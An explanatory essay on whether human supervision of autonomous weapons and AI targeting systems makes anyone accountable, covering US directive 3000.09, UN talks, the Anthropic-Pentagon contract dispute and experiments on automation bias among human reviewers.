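# Human supervision of autonomous weapons: does it make anyone accountable?

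## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous weapon and to answer for it?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Simple versions have existed for decades, and the war in Ukraine has brought cheap drones with onboard computers much closer to this kind of autonomy. Governments and manufacturers often respond to worries about these weapons by promising that a person will supervise them. That promise involves two separate questions: whether the supervisor can prevent a wrongful killing, and whether anyone answers for one that happens anyway.

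The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a 2025 attack that shows what supervision can look like in practice. A Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and a navigator, Bober, flew a small quadcopter towards Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, where a surveillance drone had picked up signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Another pilot had already attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming had cut the radio link each time. For the third attempt, the unit used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Bober checked the camera image of one building, then a digital map, and agreed that they had the right place. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone flew on under its own guidance. It lost its connection to the crew on the way down, kept going, and exploded against an outside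 wall while another drone filmed. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

Most of the morally important decisions came before the switch. People read the surveillance signs as an enemy position and decided to attack it a third time, and Bober and Lipa matched the picture to the map and chose the moment of release. The software then kept the building in view and adjusted heading and speed. After the signal dropped, nobody could call off the attack. If a villager had walked out of the warehouse during the descent, the crew might have seen it on the second drone's video but could not have intervened.

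The same article describes a contrasting field demonstration by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells a module that lets a pilot mark a target on screen and hand over the final approach. Its test pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving company car, took his hands off the controls, and twice took command back just before impact. The override needed a working radio link, but pilots want the module for the moments when they expect to lose that link. They are therefore most likely to lose the power to stop an attack in the conditions the module was built for. The distance it covers has also grown, from the last 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by summer 2025.

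### Autonomous weapons and the "loop"

The Borysivka strike would not count as an autonomous attack under either of the two most useful definitions. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on autonomy in weapons, reserves "autonomous" for a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that only attacks targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last stretch. Similarly, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that "locking on" to a target a person has already chosen does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A source close to the Bumblebee's maker told Janes (2026), a defence publication, that the company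 deliberately designed the drone's software to identify possible targets and let the operator choose among them.

In an autonomous weapon, the ICRC's paper explains, sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the object that sets the weapon off, and probably will not know which one it will be, or exactly when and where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the US directive does not apply to mines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes.

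Human control is usually described in terms of a loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an analysis of Ukrainian practice on a national-security site, gives the common meanings. With a human in the loop, the system can use force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system attacks without authorisation while a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. The Bumblebee crew were in the loop. The operator of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles, can be on the loop. When too many missiles come in at once, the operator switches on an algorithm that picks and shoots them down. Reports of weapons used with humans out of the loop are recent. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes one such case, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and Small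 Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes another, a one-off Ukrainian battlefield test.

A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, since the US directive lists "operator-supervised" systems as one kind of autonomous weapon. Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described an example to Jordan Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires a radar-seeking missile at what he believes is an enemy radar. After some distance the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. The radar might be on the roof of a hospital. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

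The same hardware can also change category depending on the orders its users follow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in the field operators have had to approve each attack. In a harder case from the article, a commander approves a swarm attack on a particular formation of tanks, which the directive allows as a "specific target group", but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them down one by one and hits something else, there is no clear answer, according to the article, to whether the commander selected that target, and it is doubtful that anyone could say how far the commander's criminal responsibility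 would reach.

### When a person approves what software proposes

A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes targets or attacks for a person to approve. It does not fire by itself, and the ICRC treats it as a separate concern from autonomous weapons. In principle the difference is large, because a person decides on each proposal before any strike.

Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and people validate the targets and allocate the munitions. That is about one asset every fifty seconds, day and night. Many analysts share the work, so the figure does not show how long any one of them spends on a target, and Ukrainian officials insist that the software filters information for human judgement and does not replace it. But at some volume a tired analyst starts to confirm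 proposals he cannot check. The record then shows that a person agreed, although the software in effect selected the target.

Schneider gave an everyday example of this. His coding assistant kept asking for permission to act, and he kept pressing the key to grant it. Eventually he looked up how to turn the requests off. The habit formed partly because nothing had gone wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the broader tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, sometimes despite conflicting evidence. Horowitz worries about it more than about rogue drones. He argued that training and procedures restrain operators in the field but do not necessarily apply to senior commanders reading recommendations on a dashboard.

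So whether a person clicks to approve a strike or the weapon fires by itself, we still have to ask whether anyone actually judged that the target was lawful. The person approving a strike has the advantage of being able, at least in principle, to look at the specific target at the time, while the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make. That advantage matters a good deal if the person has the means to use it. Without those means, the click is oversight on paper, meaning supervision that satisfies the rule but gives the person no real chance to change the outcome.

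### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose the warehouse at Borysivka had sheltered a family instead of a drone team. People would say someone was "responsible", and they could mean any of four things.

Causal responsibility concerns what produced the deaths. The causes include the misread surveillance images, Bober's agreement, Lipa's switch, the guidance software, and perhaps even the jamming that led the unit to choose this drone. A machine can be causally responsible because something can be a cause without having a mind.

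Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew or should have known and what else they could have done. If the images showed no sign of a family and the crew checked them carefully, Lipa may deserve little blame for causing the deaths.

Legal liability exists where a rule imposes punishment or a duty to pay. It does not always match blame. A law may make a manufacturer pay for a defect that nobody could have foreseen, and a careless officer may escape conviction because the crime requires intent.

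Accountability, the fourth, describes what people have to do after the event. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and many later writers use his definition. The actor is obliged "to explain and to justify" their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

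Under this definition, the actor must be obliged to come forward, so a press statement that an army chooses to issue does not qualify. Publishing information is not enough either, because publication does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. The actor must also face possible consequences, which may be informal, such as a ruined career. Bovens holds that this possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Consequences need not actually follow, so an officer whom an inquiry questions and clears has still been accountable in the full sense.

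Accountability is also the process by which people answer the other three questions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes it as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", along with applying standards and building the capacity to sanction. If no forum takes up the case, the family's relatives may never learn whether the images, the crew or the software was at fault.

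This is why the common reassurance that people remain legally accountable does not settle much. Horowitz told Schneider that US policy and law require human responsibility and accountability for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. The ICRC likewise holds that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. Both are right that the duty falls on people. But Schneider asked what good such rules are if the leadership disregards them and no inspector general is left to object. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with the Pentagon's respect for the law, not an argument against autonomous weapons in particular. His reply is fair, but it implies that the use of a supervised weapon can be no more accountable than the institution using it.

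### Two tests

Supervision can prevent a wrongful attack only if the supervisor has five things: information about the target and its surroundings that does not come solely from the system being supervised, enough time to weigh that information, the competence to understand both the weapon and the situation, the authority to refuse without being punished for it, and a working means to stop the attack. A skilled officer with excellent information but only two seconds to act cannot intervene, and neither can one with ten minutes and a dead radio link. The Borysivka crew seem to have had most of the five until Lipa flipped the switch. Once the signal dropped, they had no means to stop the attack, so a supervisor's ability to prevent harm can change within a single attack.

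Writers on military AI disagree about where in the process this control has to sit. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use, and that militaries may have to limit such systems to a speed humans can keep up with. The Cipher Brief points to Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones without a person approving each shot. In a mass attack, requiring approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. On this view, accountability cannot rest on an operator's final approval and has to extend to the people who designed the system and set its rules. The two positions can be reconciled, because somebody needs control at the time to stop a particular wrongful strike, but an inquiry into who should answer for one may have to go back months, to whoever decided that nobody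 would have that control.

Accountability has a separate four-part test: a record of what the system and its operators did, an independent reviewer, a duty to answer the reviewer's questions, and possible consequences. Bovens accepts an actor's superior as the reviewer, but this test requires independence because in war the superior has often approved the operation and so has reasons to find it sound.

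Supervision and accountability can each exist without the other. An operator might watch a drone approach a vehicle, see clearly that it is an ambulance, have a minute and a working button to abort the strike, and let it go ahead. If the unit then deletes the video and nobody outside it ever asks, the drone was supervised but no one answers for the deaths. In another case, an air-defence battery might shoot down a passenger plane in less time than its operator needs to read the screen. If the full log goes to an outside inquiry, and the general who ordered the battery's fast setting has to testify and loses the command, someone has answered for the deaths even though the operator never had a chance to prevent them. Over time, accountability may improve supervision. Bovens notes that accountability also works by anticipation, so a general who expects such an inquiry might choose a slower setting.

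Police body cameras are a useful comparison because police forces also adopted them to make the use of force accountable, and because a camera provides a record but not a reviewer, a duty to answer or consequences. Researchers have also had years to measure what happened to police conduct and discipline after cameras were introduced, which nobody has yet been able to do for the supervision of autonomous weapons.

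## What do the current rules require of the human?

Directive 3000.09 lets the US military develop and use autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and also ones that no operator supervises. It does not require a human operator "in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities, although a US defence official described it that way in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive determines which weapons need an extra round of review, but it doesn't ban any. Lawfare, a site on national-security law, reports that people inside and outside the Pentagon often mistakenly think it bans certain weapons.

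### Directive 3000.09

The central rule of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapons must be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", set a minimum time for a decision or list the decisions that a person must take. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, noted in an annotated copy for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the phrase has been a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

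The US government has defended the vagueness. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and setting, and that human judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon and does not require manual control of it. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a torpedo searching for a warship in an empty sea needs less watching than a swarm above a town. But the effect of a flexible standard depends on who applies it, and here the officials who decide what is appropriate belong to the department that wants the weapon.

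Some other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. The controls must show the system's status and which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and must let trained operators switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

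A supervisor needs information, time, competence, authority and a means to stop the attack. The directive addresses competence most fully and the means to stop the attack in part. It requires feedback about the state of the machine, but not a view of the target that is independent of the machine's own sensors. It doesn't set a minimum time for an operator to decide, or protect an operator who refuses. A commander could choose the area, hours and class of target, activate the weapon, and comply with the directive without seeing any individual target.

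### Who reviews new weapons

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Before development, the officials verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has been shown to perform under realistic conditions and that its legal review is complete. A weapon has to go through the process again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

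A weapon that fails this review should never reach a battlefield. But all the reviewers work for the Pentagon, as do the members of the working group that advises them. The reviewers also examine a weapon before anyone has used it, so their approval cannot establish whether a particular attack was justified.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are, so it matters a great deal whether a person has "selected" a target. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The Phalanx fits this description. But equipment can have people inside it, such as the crew or passengers of a misidentified aircraft. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jamming. Exempt weapons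 still need a legal review and must still meet the judgement standard.

Any one of the reviewing officials may also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The policy binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has carried out drone strikes abroad.

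An investigator with access to the paperwork could easily prove some breaches, such as fielding a weapon with no signed approval, recorded exemption or waiver. Proving a breach of the judgement standard would require evidence such as test reports in which trained operators could not follow what the system was doing, or combat data showing that it attacked outside the area its commander had set. The combat data may not exist, because the directive calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit but does not require an audit log of every attack.

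The Pentagon's inspector general and the committees of Congress can ask for these papers. Most other people have little chance of seeing them. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Even Congress may not hear of a waiver unless a law requires the Pentagon to report it. One measure, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, would require the department to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and to include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

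### The 2026 revision

The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

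The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wanted from the new version, which is to ensure the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Its paragraph headed "Accountability" makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting the civil liberties of Americans. None of these duties covers a foreign villager killed by a drone. Under a closing clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court.

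The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would go further and write the judgement standard and the review process into law. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

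This would do more for accountability than a better definition of "appropriate" because it would give investigators something to examine. But the draft does not require approval of each attack either, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It would also leave much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to put robust safeguards in the bill.

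### Meaningful human control

The main rival to the American phrase is "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, called for it in 2013. The group started from two cases that it expected most people to reject. In the first, a machine uses force with no human control. In the second, a person is in the loop but hardly controls anything, pressing a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening. Article 36 chose "meaningful" to rule out both cases and left governments to negotiate what else the word should cover. It later suggested that meaningful control should include predictable technology, accurate information for the user, the chance for timely judgement and intervention, and a system of accountability.

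Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered a fuller definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people control an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The paper turns this into two conditions for a system, which it defines as the machine together with the people and institutions around it.

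The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If there is a good reason not to attack, the system should behave differently because of it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

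In the earlier example, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. Suppose one drone finds a tank whose crew have climbed out with their hands up. It recognises the tank's shape and attacks, killing the crew. The commander had a reason to attack the tank while it was fighting, but a decisive reason to spare the crew once they surrendered. The drone's software responded only to the tank's shape and would have attacked in either case, so it did not track the commander's reasons.

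Whether tracing also failed depends on what people knew. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer knew that the software could not recognise surrender but considered its use in battle to be the army's business. The commander accepted responsibility for the attack but believed, after an impressive demonstration, that the drones would hold their fire. Tracing would fail because nobody had knowingly taken responsibility for this risk, even if an investigator could name everyone involved. If instead the army had trained the commander on the limitation and the commander launched anyway, tracing would succeed and it would be much clearer whom to blame, but tracking would still fail and the weapon would be no safer.

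Adding an operator who must approve every attack but sees only a box drawn around a tank changes neither result. If the operator has live video, a working link and enough time to notice the raised hands, the drone and operator together may satisfy tracking. Having a human in the loop is therefore not enough under the theory, and it may not be necessary either. A weapon that nobody watches could in principle meet both conditions, for instance a system confined to a stretch of sea where only enemy warships could trigger it, under a commander who understands its limits.

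One difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. A commander may want the tanks destroyed almost regardless of the harm, while the law requires that the crew be protected once they surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant moral reasons count, but people who disagree about a strike often disagree about which reasons are relevant, so the word can be as vague as "appropriate." Even so, their account gives investigators more to test. They can change one morally important fact in a trial and see whether the system behaves differently, check training records, and ask the people involved what they knew. But no one can demand those trials or answers until a government or a treaty turns the theory into a rule.

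Some governments have adopted similar language, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several versions. The British defence ministry's AI rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while its wider doctrine uses "meaningful human control" and explains it as "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These phrases are nearly as open to interpretation as the American one, and none of them by itself settles whether somebody must approve an attack.

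### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is that these systems should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles also allow interaction between people and machines to take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, so a government is free to put most of the human judgement into design and planning and very little into the attack. The principles are not legally binding,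 and they do not provide for inspections or require governments to report. A government that blamed a machine for a massacre would contradict them. If it claimed that a responsible commander had been in charge, other governments could ask for the records but could not compel it to produce them.

A group of government experts has since worked on a more detailed draft, known as the rolling text. The 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term and the campaigners' term. It also proposed limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. An inquiry could check a mission plan and a log against these limits much more easily than against a general commitment to judgement. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations.

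The treaty's review conference, which Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, listed for 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide on those negotiations. It reached a compromise a day late. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reported that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the agreement lacked a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to American and Russian opposition.

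The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. It prefers the word "judgment" to "control" because it does not want a rule that implies an operator must steer or approve every attack. Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. The Red Cross agrees that existing law applies to these weapons, but also wants binding new rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and strictly limit the rest. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and many others also want a treaty.

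Supporters of a treaty have the better case on accountability. A voluntary text gives nobody the right to an answer, and two of the countries most able to build these weapons have had years to show that voluntary commitments lead to disclosure but have not done so. But a binding treaty would not be enough by itself. A new protocol would apply only to states that accept it, and if it repeated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" without requiring states to keep records or report incidents, other parties would have a legal right to complain but little evidence to use.

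### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was already supplying the US military, tried to impose a stricter rule than the directive through its contract. It insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January, the Arms Control Association reports, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In the negotiations with Anthropic this became a demand for access for "all lawful purposes".

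Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The Pentagon answered that the law already governs what soldiers may do and that a private supplier should not have a veto over military operations. The Pentagon has a point, because a company is not accountable to voters and could withdraw a tool that troops depend on. But requiring only that weapons be used lawfully is a weak limit, since US law and policy allow weapons that attack without anyone's approval. Anthropic's limit would have ruled out some uses that the directive permits.

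When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. According to the contract language OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract cites Directive 3000.09.

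That condition restricts much less than it appears to, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. There may be few cases in which policy "requires human control" in the sense most readers would assume. OpenAI argued that it had other protections. It would provide its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to run on board a drone, and it would keep its own safety systems and involve cleared staff. These measures make it harder to put a model inside a weapon, but they would do less to stop someone using a model in a data centre to propose targets.

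The June memorandum has since made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier may still negotiate limits on use, but it will find it harder to enforce them by switching the system off.

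Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures against the company, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation, made under another statute, while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional and concerned how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it. Neither decided how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

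To show a breach of a limit like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, someone would need records of how the military had connected the model to a weapon and what the model did without a person's approval. The military holds most of those records, often on classified networks. The company could demand them only as far as its contract allows, and it might risk losing the contract by doing so. Relatives of someone killed in an attack are not parties to the contract, so they could not use it to demand the records.

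## Can a supervisor catch a targeting system's mistakes?

American policy and most of the proposals at the UN rely on people to notice when a system has picked the wrong target. People notice some of these mistakes, but in experiments they let many through and sometimes reject correct advice. How well they do depends largely on whether they can check the target themselves and how long they have.

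In a hypothetical example, a targeting decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, such as homes or clinics misidentified as military positions. A reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong targets (30%) and, by mistake, 18 of the right ones (2%). The reviewer approves the other 952, of which 70 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.4%.

The review is worth having because it spares 30 homes and clinics. But 70 wrong attacks still go ahead, and each now has a person's approval on file. We would need both rejection rates to know how much protection the reviewer gives, and we can't learn either one from an assurance that a human approved every strike.

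### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The best-known reason reviewers miss a system's mistakes is automation bias. The system presents its answer before the reviewer has formed one. Checking that answer means finding other images, reading reports and perhaps calling someone, while accepting it takes one click. So the reviewer glances at the picture, sees something that fits, and approves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) also describes a less innocent reason, called moral buffering. An operator who defers to the machine can share the guilt for a bad outcome with the people who decided to use it.

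Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An operator who approves a strike on a house because the software has labelled it a depot makes an error of commission. An operator who lets a strike continue as an ambulance drives up, because no alert appeared, makes an error of omission. Experiments on military targeting have mostly measured errors of commission, although errors of omission may matter more for an operator who is on the loop.

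Developers can unintentionally strengthen operators' habit of agreeing with the system. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, imagines testers who keep rejecting a system's correct identifications whenever something nearby looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting object from the display, the testers start to agree with the software, and the test scores improve. Each step is reasonable, but if the object is ever a real school bus, the operator will not see it.

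Declining vigilance is mainly a problem for people who watch a system run. After hours of watching a screen that almost never requires action, a person's attention drifts, and they can miss a brief signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments appear and vanish, whereas a radiologist can keep an image open until satisfied. An analyst who approves targets one by one is closer to the radiologist, while an operator on the loop is closer to a participant in those experiments, because a civilian may be visible for only a few seconds before impact.

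That analyst faces a different problem. People are bad at finding things that rarely appear, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Part of the reason, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that after a long run of empty images, answering "absent" becomes a quick habit, and searchers give that answer before they reach the object. Trained radiologists and airport security officers do this too.

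Simple fixes have mostly failed to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and they also produced more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but rarity affected detection more than rewards did.

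A reviewer of military targets is looking for the system's mistakes, which are rare. They may be harder to spot than a knife in a suitcase, because a knife has a recognisable shape, while a family home may look just like the house next door that contains a command post.

The last mechanism, loss of skill, works over months or years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes more skill than the routine work did, but operators kept up their skill by doing that routine work. An analyst who has spent years building target files from photographs and intercepted calls learns to tell a command post from a busy household, but one who has only approved a machine's files may never learn to do so.

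In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took the AI away. The errors did not fade over the following trials, and they spread to ambiguous cases. The participants seemed to have learned the machine's faulty rule. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues worry about a similar effect in soldiers, who could lose ethical judgement ("moral deskilling") if they repeatedly leave hard choices to software.

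### When the system gets better

A more accurate system can make these problems worse. Its mistakes are rarer, so they are harder to spot. Reviewers who keep seeing correct proposals also come to think that checking is a waste of time, and they get less practice at recognising mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that users in military headquarters will likewise question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, while its ranking and filtering increasingly determine what they see.

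Suppose the developers of the system in the example cut its errors from 100 in 1,000 to 10, but the reviewer grows less watchful and catches only one of them. Nine wrong targets get through instead of 70, so the better software saves lives even though the reviewer now prevents few errors.

Suppose the army then moves into a city where the buildings look different, and the system goes back to getting 100 targets in 1,000 wrong. The reviewer still catches one in ten of the mistakes, so 90 wrong targets get through, more than with the original system. It may take a while for anyone to notice, because the reviewer has spent months seeing the software be right 99 times out of 100. Ninety wrong targets would also get through if the software stayed accurate but the commander used the time it saved to process 10,000 targets instead of 1,000.

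### When nobody can see why the system chose a target

Maoz (2026), a neuroscientist, argues in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War* that a human reviewer's control over the AI is an illusion because we don't really understand its inner workings. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that people who cannot understand why a system produced an output may be less able to respond when an error is developing.

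Suppose a model classifies a house as a likely weapons store, and the reviewer sees only an aerial photograph and a confidence score of 91%. The classification may rest mostly on vans that arrive at night and leave before dawn, which would also fit a bakery. A reviewer who knew this could ask whether there is a bakery in the street, but the score doesn't show which evidence to check.

Explanations from the system may not help a supervisor much. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

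But a reviewer can find out what is inside the house without knowing how the model found it, and a recent photograph of people queuing for bread would settle the question. The argument therefore goes too far if it means that nobody can check an opaque system. Transparency would not guarantee a proper check either. A reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, points to the 2026 strike on Minab in Iran. Analysts, lawyers and commanders all approved that target, although they could have discovered from open satellite imagery that it was civilian. The reply recommends judging the whole process, including the people in it, against a clear performance standard.

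That recommendation is sensible, and it does not require anyone to read the model's intentions. But a performance test covers only the conditions the testers thought of. Without knowing what the model relies on, nobody can predict which change of city, season or enemy tactics will make it fail.

### What the experiments found

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported the most alarming results. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried, listen to a robot's judgment, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong. Its advice was random and disagreed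 with their first answer half the time.

When the robot disagreed, 135 students in a laboratory reversed their identification in 58% of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% before they heard the robot to 54% after it disagreed, and accuracy online fell from 65% to 41%. People who stuck to their answer after the robot happened to agree became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

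The participants had no way to check, because the symbol was gone, their memory of it was hazy, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. In that position, it is reasonable to defer to a partner who seems competent. The study is good evidence that people cannot recognise a useless adviser without feedback. It is much weaker evidence about an analyst who can zoom in on the building, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

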